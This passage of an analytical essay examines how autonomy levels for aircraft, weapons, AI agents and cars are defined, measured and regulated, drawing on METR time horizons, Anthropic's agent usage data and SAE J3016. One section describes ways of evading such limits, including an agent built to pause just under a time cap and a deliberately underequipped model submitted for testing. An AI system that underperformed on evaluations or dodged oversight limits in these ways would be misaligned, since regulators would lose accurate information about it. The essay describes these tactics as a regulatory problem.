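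The problem was that pilots can switch the features on and off separately. A flight director displays guidance on how to steer, an autopilot does the steering, and an autothrottle controls engine power. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (AC 120-123, 2022), which advises airlines on training and procedures, gives five combinations that pilots might practise when flying manually. The letters are added here for reference.

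| | Flight director | Autopilot | Autothrottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | On | Off | On |
| B | On | Off | Off |
| C | Off | Off | Off |
| D | On | On | Off |
| E | Off | Off | On |

C is the lowest, since everything is off. B adds the flight director, so it is higher than C, and A and D each add something to B. But A and D have no obvious order. In A the pilot steers and the machine controls the power, and in D these roles are swapped. B and E can't be ranked either. An airline could count the features that are on, but that would put A and D at the same level even though the pilot's job in one is almost the reverse of the job in the other.

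This matters when something goes wrong. Some airlines told confused pilots to turn off all automatic flight features until they had sorted out the problem. The working group thought this might be too simple, because in some aircraft it may be better to turn off the autopilot and leave the automatic thrust on. An instruction to "go down one level" would have a similar fault, because it would remove features in a fixed order regardless of which one was causing the trouble.

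The finding rests on interviews and other references, and the group did not report how many airlines had abandoned their levels. Other airlines still told pilots to use the highest level of automation possible for the circumstances. But the airlines that abandoned their levels had trained users, few features and strong reasons to want a clear rule, which are good conditions for making levels work.

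### Gaps, ageing and evasion

A list of what each level covers can leave things out deliberately. Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* cites the airlines as part of a wider case against levels, and also points to a gap in the driving standard. The standard leaves automatic emergency braking out of its levels because it counts only sustained control, although braking is part of controlling a car's motion. A car that stops itself to avoid hitting a pedestrian can therefore be at level 0, "no driving automation", which could surprise a buyer who takes the name literally.

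Function lists go out of date, though more slowly than technique lists. The American Medical Association had to revise its definitions after about four years, but it kept the three categories. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon has hardly changed since 2012, perhaps because it mentions no technology, and perhaps also because "select" is vague enough to fit almost anything. The Pentagon's directive requires a new review if an approved autonomous weapon's algorithms, missions or targets change substantially enough to fall outside the earlier approval. This is a sensible way to handle updates, but whether a change is substantial is another matter of degree.

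Sellers can also arrange their products to suit a list. A company might split a legal product into three programs, one to choose the arguments, one to draft the claim and one to file it. Each could pass as assistive if a lawyer carries the work from one program to the next, even if the lawyer adds nothing. A company can also bundle one function that runs by itself into a large package and advertise the whole package as autonomous.

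The directive's rule on mixed modes makes it harder to hide an autonomous function by bundling it with others. It offers less protection against splitting a system into parts, because the directive does not apply to unarmed platforms. Software on an unarmed drone could propose targets to an operator, who spends one second approving each target and then sends a missile. On paper, the operator has selected every target and the missile is semi-autonomous. A regulator could classify the drone, the software and the missile together, but would then have to decide where the system ends.

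### Where a list works

Lists still work well when the functions are few, change little and are easy to observe. Anyone in a cockpit can see whether the autopilot is on, but people who agree on everything a program has done may disagree about whether it did any "legal reasoning".

The FAA still uses categories, but it now applies them to tasks. Its *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) starts from the principle that designers automate specific tasks, not whole aircraft, and treats "autonomous aircraft" as too broad a term for setting requirements. The framework proposes four categories, distinguished by the answers to three questions.

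| Category | Can the automation perform the task? | Must the pilot monitor it? | Can the pilot perform the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alternative | Yes | No | Yes |
| Autonomous | Yes | No | No |

These questions are much easier to answer than whether an aircraft is semi-autonomous. They also separate two kinds of system that other scales often combine. Alternative automation needs no supervision while it is running, but the pilot can do the task in conditions the automation can't handle. With autonomous automation, the pilot has no way to do the task, so the FAA requires the automation to handle all possible conditions.

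The answers still depend on how someone describes the task. An autopilot performs the task of holding a set altitude but only assists with the task of flying to Denver. The FAA accepts that a broad task such as navigation may need to be broken into smaller ones. It also warns that the automated tasks together can be complex enough to create a risk that a pilot could miss by considering them one at a time. The framework is a first proposal, so there is no record yet of how well it works.

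Lawyers already have a list of functions that could serve the same purpose. Eliot quotes the American Bar Association's model definition of practising law, which covers advising people on their rights, preparing legal documents, representing people before a court or similar body, and negotiating for them. The list is short and does not depend on technology, but its entries are too broad. Representing someone includes both filing documents and appearing at a hearing, and Garfield does much of the filing but does not appear at hearings.

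A better list for legal software would consist of smaller events that leave a record, such as sending a letter, issuing a claim, accepting a settlement or speaking at a hearing. For each one, an auditor could check whether the software did it and whether a person approved it first. People who disagree about Garfield's level could probably agree on nearly every entry.

They would still need a rule for turning the entries into a level, and the airlines got stuck on this step. They could copy the Pentagon and set the level by the most autonomous function, but Garfield would then count as domain-autonomous because it looks up companies without asking. Setting the level by the least autonomous function would make almost every product assistive. Neither result is reasonable. Suing a company matters far more than looking it up, so the rule would have to give some functions more weight than others.

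## Can autonomy be measured and a cut-off set?

One way to weigh functions against each other is to give each a number, combine the numbers and start each level at a chosen total. Researchers have proposed several such measures, each of which captures a different real property of a system. The formulas don't determine the cut-offs between levels, so those have to be chosen on other grounds.

### Scoring the mission, the surroundings and the operator

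In the 2000s, a working group led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology developed a framework called Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS). It scores a system on mission complexity, environmental complexity and independence from humans. A robot that crosses open ground in daylight therefore scores lower than one that searches a collapsed building, even if both work without an operator. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (Pittman, 2024) quotes Huang and colleagues, who wrote in 2007 that autonomy "cannot be separated from its context of mission and environmental complexity".

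To apply ALFUS, raters break the mission into subtasks and score each one on several measures under each heading. Mission complexity includes the number of subtasks and decisions. Environmental complexity covers terrain, weather and moving obstacles, and independence covers how often the operator steps in and how much of the operator's time the system takes up. The raters then take weighted averages, working up from the subtasks to a score for the whole mission on a scale that runs to 10. Users choose the weights, which is sensible because a farmer and a bomb-disposal team care about different things. But a small change in weights can reverse a ranking, as it did for the two travel assistants.

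Agreeing on weights would not settle how to combine the scores under the three headings. Suppose raters score a remotely piloted submarine and a warehouse robot that works alone. The scores are invented.

| | Mission | Environment | Independence | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted submarine | 9 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Warehouse robot | 3 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 60 |

The submarine is more autonomous by the average, although a person controls its every movement. Multiplying the scores corrects this, and a 2020 measure by Antsaklis, which Pittman lists, multiplies its two components. But a very low score on one heading then nearly cancels high scores on the others, so a robot that does a trivial job without supervision scores close to zero. A rater could avoid choosing between averaging and multiplying by reporting the three scores separately, but the buyer would then have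 more information about the system and still no level for it.

### Judging a system from its behaviour

Scoring a system's independence requires knowing how often its operator steps in. A 2021 measure by Meakin, which Pittman also reviews, takes the number of changes in a system's environment, subtracts the number of interactions with a supervisor, and divides the result by the number of changes. A drone that faces 50 changes and needs its supervisor for five of them scores 0.9.

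An outside observer usually doesn't have that information. A soldier who sees an unfamiliar drone has no record of its operator's actions, no list of its goals and no source code to inspect. Pittman's own measure is for this situation. It compares what the system does with a table of what a human would do:

*L* ≡ ε(Σ*H*ₐ, Σ*O*ₐ)

*H*ₐ is the human actions, *O*ₐ is the observed ones, and both sums run over the period of observation. The function ε is an edit distance, which usually counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. If, according to the table, a human driver brakes, turns left and accelerates, while the observed car brakes, accelerates, turns left and accelerates, the sequences differ by one insertion, so the distance is 1.

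Pittman converts the distance into a level from 1 to 5. Scores from 0 to 1.9 give level 1, scores from 2.0 to 2.9 give level 2, and so on up to 5.9. A car that behaves exactly as the table predicts has a distance of zero and is rated level 1, while a car that drives strangely scores higher. Pittman treats the result as a minimum, because observation can't reveal the most a system could do. The human-like car's rating is therefore true but uninformative. Treating the score as a minimum doesn't justify the erratic car's higher rating, since its behaviour might equally come from a fault or a drunk driver.

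A person steering by remote control could also produce the same movements as software. The movements alone wouldn't show who chose them, which is what most autonomy scales are meant to describe. Pittman presents the measure as a theoretical framework and its algorithm as a loose illustration, so it would be unfair to judge it as a finished instrument, but the remote-control problem would affect any measure that relies on outward behaviour alone.

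### Measuring what an agent can finish

AI agents are easier to test than unfamiliar drones, because researchers can give them tasks and count the successes. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, define autonomy as the most complex kind of task that an agent can reliably complete without help. They first convert a record of an agent's clicks and commands into a tree of steps, with broad goals at the top and the smallest meaningful steps at the bottom. The complexity of a task *v* is the number of smallest steps beneath it:

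complexity(*v*) = |*G* ∩ Desc(*v*)|

*G* is the set of smallest steps in the whole tree, and Desc(*v*) is the set of everything below *v*. Next they work out the agent's success rate, SR(*k*), on tasks of each complexity *k*. The agent's autonomy is the highest complexity at which that rate reaches a chosen threshold *H*:

autonomy = max {*k* | SR(*k*) ≥ *H*}

An invented agent shows how the formula behaves.

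| Steps in the task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 98% | 94% | 88% | 79% | 81% | 55% |

Wang and colleagues use 80 per cent as an example value for *H*. At that threshold the agent's autonomy is 5, even though it falls short on four-step tasks. At 85 per cent its autonomy is 3, and at 90 per cent it is 2. Their definition in words also requires statistical confidence. If the agent had tried 100 tasks of each complexity, 81 successes would be too close to 80 to give that confidence, and a careful rater would put the agent at 3.

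The measure is useful because it shows that the same agent can automate one job and only assist with another. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a system can write a standard sorting program alone but can only help someone prepare a lecture on algorithms. The measure is less useful in fields with few tests. The researchers examined 43 sets of benchmark tasks and found that legal work made up 0.3 per cent of the examples, although about 70 per cent of legal work is digital. In most fields, hardly any tasks had more than six steps. A low score for a legal agent could therefore reflect a shortage of hard legal tasks in the benchmarks.

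METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures difficulty by human working time instead. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 2025 paper that introduced the method, defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time humans typically take over tasks that the model completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, averages the times of those who succeed, and fits a curve to the model's results. The curve has roughly this form:

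probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do a task, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that probability is one half.

The horizon has grown quickly. In the 2025 paper it was about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, on the new figures, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times for the enlarged task set are estimates.

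Wang and colleagues object to using human time at all, because it mixes the difficulty of a task with the abilities of the people who attempted it. A computer, for example, can almost instantly do a long multiplication that takes a person minutes. The researchers' step count avoids this problem but treats every step as equal, so filling in a date counts as much as choosing a legal argument. They checked the count by having a language model judge whether tasks with one more step were harder, and it rated them harder in 82.6 per cent of comparisons.

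### Measuring what people let an agent do

A time horizon of a week doesn't mean that people leave a model alone for a week. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how long people actually leave agents alone. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, analysed records of its coding agent, Claude Code, and of other companies' agents that run on its models. It could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, so there it measured the length of each turn, from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

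The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It then fell a little, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people came back from holiday with more routine work.

Anthropic also measured how closely users supervise Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval for everything in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5 per cent to around 9 per cent.

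These two trends point in opposite directions if automatic approval counts as more autonomy and interruption as less. Anthropic explains that new users check each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder work, as Anthropic acknowledges, and people who keep using a product for 750 sessions may have trusted it more from the start. Under any of these explanations, a single score that added the two figures would hide the change in how people supervise the agent.

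The length of a turn also depends on why the agent stops. When Claude Code stopped on its own, it did so to offer a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of cases and to ask for missing passwords or access in 12 per cent. Both kinds of stop end the turn, but on the scale by Feng and his co-authors, stopping for a password is compatible with level 4, while letting the user choose the approach looks more like level 3. Claude Code also asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, so an agent that recognises when it is unsure will have shorter turns than one that guesses.

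These figures are much lower than METR's. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated nearly five hours, while Anthropic puts the 99.9th percentile turn at about 42 minutes. Part of the gap arises because METR's estimate is the time a person would need, and METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A task that takes a programmer five hours might take an agent 42 minutes, so the two figures could describe the same work.

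The rest comes from the setting. METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear success criteria and involve no user and no real consequences. In ordinary use, people interrupt, the agent asks questions, and most requests are small. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Its internal records offer some support for this. Between August and December 2025, success on the hardest tasks doubled while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The comparison with METR is weaker support, because a user has good reason to keep watching an agent that fails half the time.

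### How one agent gets different rankings

Suppose a bank uses a capable coding agent but requires a programmer to approve every command. The bank also has a simple script that copies files to a backup disk every night. The figures below are again invented.

| Measure | Coding agent | Backup script | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most complex task completed at least 80% of the time | 12 steps | 2 steps | Agent |
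| Share of actions it may take without approval | 0% | 100% | Script |
| Typical time working without a person | 45 seconds | 3 hours | Script |

The agent ranks first on capability and last on permission and use. If the bank turned on automatic approval, the agent would match the script on permission and its uninterrupted runs might grow to 20 minutes, but its capability would stay the same.

The right measure of autonomy depends on what someone wants to find out, as it did with the email agent whose replies an employee approved unread. Lassiter and Bent find that most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability tests. This is understandable, since these tests are the easiest to run before anyone has used the product.

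Even if evaluators agreed to measure use, they could correctly calculate opposite rankings from the same records. Lassiter and Bent list two versions of a human intervention rate, one averaged over tasks and the other calculated per step. For example, agent A might do ten tasks of 100 steps and need help once in each, while agent B does ten tasks of five steps and needs help once in each of three tasks. A needs help in 100 per cent of its tasks and B in 30 per cent, so B looks more independent. But A looks more independent when the rate is calculated per step, because it needs help in 1 per cent of its steps and B in 6 per cent.

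### Where to put the cut-off

Even if everyone accepted one measure, they would still have to decide where each level begins, and a formula helps little with that, as Pittman's bands show. The lowest band is about twice as wide as the others, and Pittman says one could stretch the whole range to fit a ten-point scale instead. Edit distance gives no reason to put a boundary at 3.0 rather than 3.4.

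The success threshold matters as much as the boundary. On the time-horizon curve, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of *h* succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of length *h*/4^(1/*b*). If *h* is 40 hours, the 80 per cent horizon is 10 hours when *b* is 1 and two and a half hours when *b* is 0.5. A law firm would probably want a success rate far above 80 per cent before it stopped checking documents. METR doesn't report a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

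The measurements are also imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives METR's estimate of the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the domain-autonomous level began at ten hours, the best estimate would put the model above the boundary, but the true figure could be well below it. Errors in the human times add to the uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, finds that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of that analysis, so the measure is much better for tracking progress than for deciding which side of a boundary a model falls on.

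Equal distances on the scale may not be equal differences in ability either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Outside that range, it rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. With cut-offs at 3 and 30 minutes, systems would therefore pass through the level between them almost at once, while the next tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to 5 hours, would be much harder.

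The choice of tasks can matter more than all of this. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons based on METR's with horizons for real work inside two AI companies. At 80 per cent success, the METR-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. According to Faisal, the real-work horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine at Google. Naam inferred the METR figures from a different capability index, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but a much smaller gap would still move a model across several levels.

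Progress also makes any fixed cut-off temporary. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the best systems would reach a boundary set at four times the current best horizon in a little over seven months. This is a serious problem if the level is supposed to pick out unusually autonomous products, because most products would soon be in it, but not if the boundary marks a danger that stays the same however many systems reach it.

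### Why an arbitrary limit works for alcohol

One reply is that the law often uses arbitrary cut-offs. Most American states forbid people to drive with a blood-alcohol level of 0.08 per cent or more, while Utah sets the limit at 0.05. Neither number marks the exact point at which a driver becomes unsafe, but both work as legal limits. On this view, a standards body should choose a cut-off for autonomy and stop looking for the true boundary.

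This is a good answer to the sorites argument, which shows only that no cut-off is uniquely correct. But the alcohol limit works because alcohol has several properties that most measures of autonomy lack.

A higher autonomy score does not always mean more danger, whereas more alcohol makes nearly everyone drive worse. A limit on autonomy alone would therefore restrict some harmless products and miss some dangerous ones. Anthropic had Claude rate nearly a million individual agent actions for autonomy and risk, each from 1 to 10. Sending meeting reminders automatically averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. These are extreme examples, and Anthropic regards the ratings as useful for comparison rather than as exact measurements.

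Two police officers who test the same driver's blood will also get nearly the same figure, and the error is small compared with the differences that matter. Software can log running time and the number of approvals exactly, so both measures can meet this condition. Time horizons can't yet meet it for the most capable models. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the task set it was then using.

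The limit also doesn't have to cover every dangerous driver, because driving while impaired is an offence in itself. Someone plainly impaired at 0.06 per cent can still be prosecuted in a state with a limit of 0.08. Without that separate offence, legislators would have to set the limit so low that it covered many safe drivers, or accept that some dangerous ones would go free.

Some limits on AI agents could satisfy all these conditions. For example, a company might let an agent spend up to £500 a day without approval. The figure is arbitrary, but anyone can check it, and a higher limit exposes the company to a larger loss. But the limit would not show whether the agent was semi-autonomous. Numerical cut-offs seem to suit particular permissions better than whole levels, because a permission can relate to one kind of harm.

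### Designing a product to stay under the limit

A driver can get under the alcohol limit only by having less alcohol in the blood, which is the law's purpose. Product makers often have more ways to get under a limit. The United States requires recreational flyers to register any drone that weighs 250 grams or more, and in 2019 the manufacturer DJI released a camera drone that weighed 249 grams. DJI had clearly designed it with the limit in mind, but the rule still did some good, since a lighter drone does less damage when it falls on someone.

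A similar limit on autonomy might achieve nothing. If agents needed a certificate to work for more than an hour without human input, a developer could make its agent stop after 55 minutes and show a "continue" button. The agent would do the same work with the same risks, and its user would learn to click without looking. A developer could also divide a long job among several agents working in parallel. Anthropic notes that this shortens turns even when nobody is trying to avoid a rule.

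Capability test results can be adjusted in a different way. METR chooses the tools and software around a model carefully and checks whether the model was allowed to process enough text, because a poor setup can make it look less capable than it is. A developer who wanted a low rating could therefore submit a badly equipped version for testing. Vendors who want a high rating, as Eliot expects legal vendors to, could train their products on tasks like those in the test.

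Regulators could respond by keeping the tests secret, changing them often and checking how people use a product after its release. Anthropic recommends more monitoring after release. It also advises against requiring a person to approve every action, arguing that this causes friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit if regulators agreed, but the example of the "continue" button supports its point.

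These precautions would not show a regulator why an agent had paused. Two agents might both stop after 55 minutes, one because it had reached a decision that its user should make and the other to stay under a one-hour limit. A cut-off based on running time would put them at the same level.

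## Can the maker's stated intention settle the level?

A developer knows why its agent stops after 55 minutes, even if an outsider can't tell. A standards body can use that knowledge by letting makers assign the level themselves, based on what they designed a system to do and what they expect of its user. SAE International did this in J3016, its standard for driving automation. The boundaries in J3016 are among the sharpest on any autonomy scale, but testing a car can confirm only the lowest of them.

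### From level 0 to level 5

J3016 classifies features, such as a parking system or a motorway system, and relies on two terms. The *dynamic driving task* is everything a driver does from moment to moment, including steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to hazards and signalling, but not choosing the destination. When a feature fails or leaves its operational design domain, the *fallback* is for someone or something to carry on driving or bring the car to a stable stop.

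In the 2021 edition, SAE International separates the levels with what amount to five questions:

1. Does the feature control steering or speed on a sustained basis? If not, it is at level 0.
2. Does it control both at once? If not, it is at level 1.
3. Does it also do all the watching and responding? If not, it is at level 2.
4. Does it also perform the fallback whenever necessary? If not, it is at level 3.
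5. Does it work only within a limited domain? If so, it is at level 4. Otherwise it is at level 5.

A driving feature is at level 1 if it controls either steering or speed, and at level 2 if it controls both. Adaptive cruise control, which manages speed, is at level 1, and so is a parking feature that steers while the driver works the pedals. Anyone can check which functions a feature controls by driving the car. Cars with separate level 1 features for speed and lane position are a little harder to classify, because they seem to reach level 2 when the driver switches both on.

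The driver's duty to supervise ends at the boundary between levels 2 and 3. A level 2 feature may detect many hazards, but its maker expects the driver to catch the rest. A level 3 user has to take over only when the car signals them to or when something obviously breaks, such as the suspension. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, says you are still driving if the maker expects you to pay attention.

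SAE International derives the user's role from a feature's design together with its instructions, so good driving alone doesn't move a feature from level 2 to level 3. Suppose a carmaker puts identical software in two models. One manual tells drivers to watch the road, while the other allows them to read until an alarm sounds. The first car is at level 2. The second can be at level 3 if its design supports that use. The feature must detect when it is about to leave the conditions it was designed for, ask the user to take over in good time, and keep driving for at least several seconds after asking.

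A level 4 feature always handles its own fallback. If the user sleeps through the alert at the end of a motorway, a level 4 car brings itself to a safe stop, while a level 3 car relies on the user to wake up. Some level 3 features can also stop safely in certain places, such as where there is a clear hard shoulder, but they stay at level 3 unless they can do it every time. This rule allows no exceptions, which is easier to defend for cars than for agents' approvals. If a car needs its user on even one trip in a thousand, the user can't safely sleep on any trip, because there is no way to know in advance which one it will be.

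Remote human help complicates the boundary between levels 3 and 4, and SAE International added terms for it in the 2021 revision. A robotaxi that stops at a blocked road and asks a remote worker for advice can still be at level 4. If it sometimes needs a remote person to perform the fallback, it is at level 3. In both cases, a passenger might see the car hesitate and then move off.

Level 5 removes the limits on the domain. The car must be able to drive wherever a typically skilled driver in its region could reasonably drive, though it may pull over and wait during a flood or a white-out snowstorm. "Typically skilled" and "reasonably" are vaguer than the rest of the definitions. The reason for a restriction also matters. A car that can drive throughout the United States may still be at level 5 if its maker keeps it out of Canada for legal or business reasons. But if the maker keeps it off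 certain American roads because the software can't handle them, it is at level 4. Someone watching the car would see that it never goes to certain places, but not why.

### What a test can show

According to Section 8.2 of the 2021 edition, manufacturers assign levels based on what they know of a feature's design, development and testing, and no complete set of tests can conclusively verify the level.

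Part of the reason is statistical. Level 4 requires a car to perform the fallback whenever necessary, and no number of successes can prove that it will. If a feature fails with probability *p* each time, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5 per cent gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A tester who watches 1,000 successful fallbacks can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 0.3 per cent, but not that it is zero. Even that assumes the tests included a realistic mix of roads, weather and breakdowns.

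Failures don't settle the level either. A level 5 feature that meets a road it can't handle does not automatically drop to level 4, and a level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still responsible for taking over. Similarly, a smoke alarm that stays silent during a fire is still a smoke alarm, though a faulty one. But if a company's alarms never went off in any fire, people would stop believing that the company had designed them as alarms. The word "automatically" allows the same conclusion about cars, though SAE International doesn't specify how many failures it would take.

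A supervised test car can count as level 4 for the same reason. The developer uses a test driver because it doesn't yet trust the software, but it intends to remove her. SAE International says it would be incorrect to call the car level 2 simply because someone has to supervise it during tests. Without this rule, a company could escape the regulations on testing autonomous cars just by employing a test driver. In December 2016, Uber carried passengers around San Francisco in self-driving Volvos without a state testing permit, arguing that the cars were not autonomous because a person had to monitor them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber obtained a permit the following year.

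Under this rule, the level may not show who is keeping the car safe now. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the operator had not been watching the road because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. Level 4 would have been a fair description of what Uber was trying to build, but that night the car's safety depended on the operator's attention.

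### Names, ranks and fractions

Under section 8.3 the levels are nominal, so a higher number doesn't mean a better or more sophisticated system. SAE International gives the example of airport shuttles on enclosed tracks, which have been at level 4 for decades, although a level 3 car for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service, has also argued that one level doesn't lead naturally to the next. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, reports that the company called the plan to develop driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit". Waymo is hardly neutral, because it competes with Tesla, which is following that plan.

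Still, the levels are more than "nominal". Each step from level 0 to level 4 adds something that the system does and the driver doesn't have to, so the levels rank systems by how much of the work they do, though not by quality or difficulty. Regulators use the order too. TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) describes China's first compulsory national safety standard for automated driving systems, which applies to levels 3 and 4.

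The ban on fractional levels also means that a level 3 feature that almost always manages its own fallback is not a "partial" level 4. Under Section 8.4, the levels are mutually exclusive, because a feature either relies on the user for some fallbacks or doesn't.

SAE International has followed the 2021 edition with one dated September 2026, which keeps levels 0 to 5 and still bases each role on the design rather than on what people actually do. The short descriptions have changed. Level 2, formerly "partial driving automation", is now driver support for steering and speed, with continual supervision necessary. This is an improvement because the description now includes the driver's duty. The new scope statement doesn't address testing or fractional levels, so it doesn't show whether the detailed rules on those have changed. The international counterpart of J3016 has been under revision since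 August 2023, and the German standards institute lists it as a committee draft.

### When a maker prefers the lower level

Outsiders can partly check the level a maker assigns by reading the manual, looking at the controls and seeing whether the car warns its user before it leaves its domain. A regulator may also be able to demand design documents and internal test results. If a car never asks anyone to take over and can't stop safely by itself, its maker can't credibly claim level 3 or 4.

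Claims that are too low are much harder to challenge. SAE International treats the capabilities listed for each level as minimums, so a feature that drives very well is still at level 2 if its maker expects the driver to supervise. A company in another industry, such as legal software, could do the same by stating that a lawyer must check every draft. A rule based on design intent would then keep its product out of the domain-autonomous level, even if the drafts were excellent and few lawyers read them.

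Eliot expected vendors to argue for higher levels, but Tesla has often wanted customers to expect a high level and regulators to accept a low one. In 2016 it announced that all its new cars had the hardware for full self-driving, and in July 2020 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said he was confident that the basic functions for level 5 would be complete that year. That November, a Tesla lawyer told the California DMV that the company's feature for city streets was at level 2 and would stay there in its final release.

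Level 2 had a large practical advantage for Tesla. California's rules on testing autonomous vehicles apply to levels 3 to 5. Companies need a permit and trained test drivers, and must report crashes and each time the automation disengages. Level 2 features are exempt. Tesla could therefore release unfinished software to its customers, about 400,000 in the United States and Canada by early 2023, and have them supervise it on public roads.

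William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer, argued in 2022 that these cars should count as level 4 prototypes. They had a reasonable case under section 8.2. If Tesla meant the software to eventually drive without supervision, its customers were in effect test drivers, and needing a test driver doesn't make a level 4 design level 2. Tesla could reply that the city-streets feature was a separate product that it meant to keep at level 2. Both sides could accept that design intent determines the level and still disagree about whether to classify the current feature or what Tesla hoped it would become.

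A company's instructions can also conflict. In December 2025 Musk said that Tesla's newest software would let drivers text, depending on the surrounding traffic. But the product's name by then included "Supervised", and texting at the wheel is illegal in most states. A driver who believed Musk would be supervising less than the manual required. The written instructions seem the better guide to the level, since Tesla's designers and lawyers had to approve them, but a chief executive's public statements are also evidence of what a company expects its customers to do.

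### How regulators have responded to Tesla

The DMV told a state senator in January 2022 that it was reconsidering whether Tesla's software should come under the testing rules. Its main action that year, though, was to accuse Tesla of misleading customers by using the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" in its advertising. In December 2025 the DMV adopted a judge's decision against the company and threatened a 30-day suspension of its licence to sell cars in the state. Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and in February 2026 the DMV announced that it would not suspend the licence.

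The DMV could dispute Tesla's product names without rejecting its claim that the system is level 2. The claim helped the DMV, because a level 2 system requires the driver to supervise it, which makes names that suggest the car drives itself misleading. A regulator that can't prove a maker has chosen the wrong level can at least insist that the maker's advertisements match the level it chose.

Federal regulators have also acted on Tesla's systems without changing their level. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) doesn't approve cars before sale, but it can investigate defects and seek recalls at any level, so the Level 2 status that exempted Tesla from permit requirements didn't exempt it from federal action. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot's controls might not do enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. In October 2025 NHTSA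 opened an investigation into nearly 2.9 million cars with Full Self-Driving, after reports that some had run red lights or entered the wrong lane.

Tesla's ride services show how much can depend on where an employee sits. The table describes them at launch in 2025, along with the feature that ordinary customers use.

| Service | Person responsible for supervision | Level | Regulatory effect |
|---|---|---|---|
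| Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | Owner in the driver's seat | 2 | No state permit for autonomous testing |
| San Francisco Bay Area rides | Employee in the driver's seat | 2 | Ordinary permit for chartered cars |
| Austin robotaxis | Employee in the front passenger seat | Tesla reports crashes in the federal category for levels 3 to 5 | Must report even some minor crashes |

California's Public Utilities Commission had not given Tesla permission to carry the public in autonomous vehicles, so the Bay Area service needed a driver and a level 2 feature. The Austin service used closely related software. Classifying the two services differently is consistent with J3016, since the person in the car had a different role in each. But this lets a company choose which rules to follow partly by deciding where that person sits.

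Tesla later removed the employee from some of the Austin cars. It expanded that service in June 2026, according to iTech Post's *Tesla Launches Larger Unsupervised Robotaxi Service in Austin as Autonomous Vehicles Grow* (2026). Tesla also asked Nevada for permission to run up to 5,000 robotaxis in Las Vegas. The regulator allowed 10 in August, limited them to 45 miles per hour and barred them from collecting passengers at the airport, according to Popa's *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10* (2026). The regulator can easily check each of these conditions without deciding whether Tesla has described its intentions honestly.

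Level 2 is much harder to claim for the Cybercab, a Tesla model with no steering wheel. Nobody inside could take over, so a level 2 version would need a remote driver supervising it continuously. Leaving out the steering wheel is better evidence of Tesla's intention than any label, because it is expensive to reverse. Dow (2026) reports in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that Tesla may deliver the first Cybercabs to customers by the end of 2026, but that the buyers won't be able to use them.

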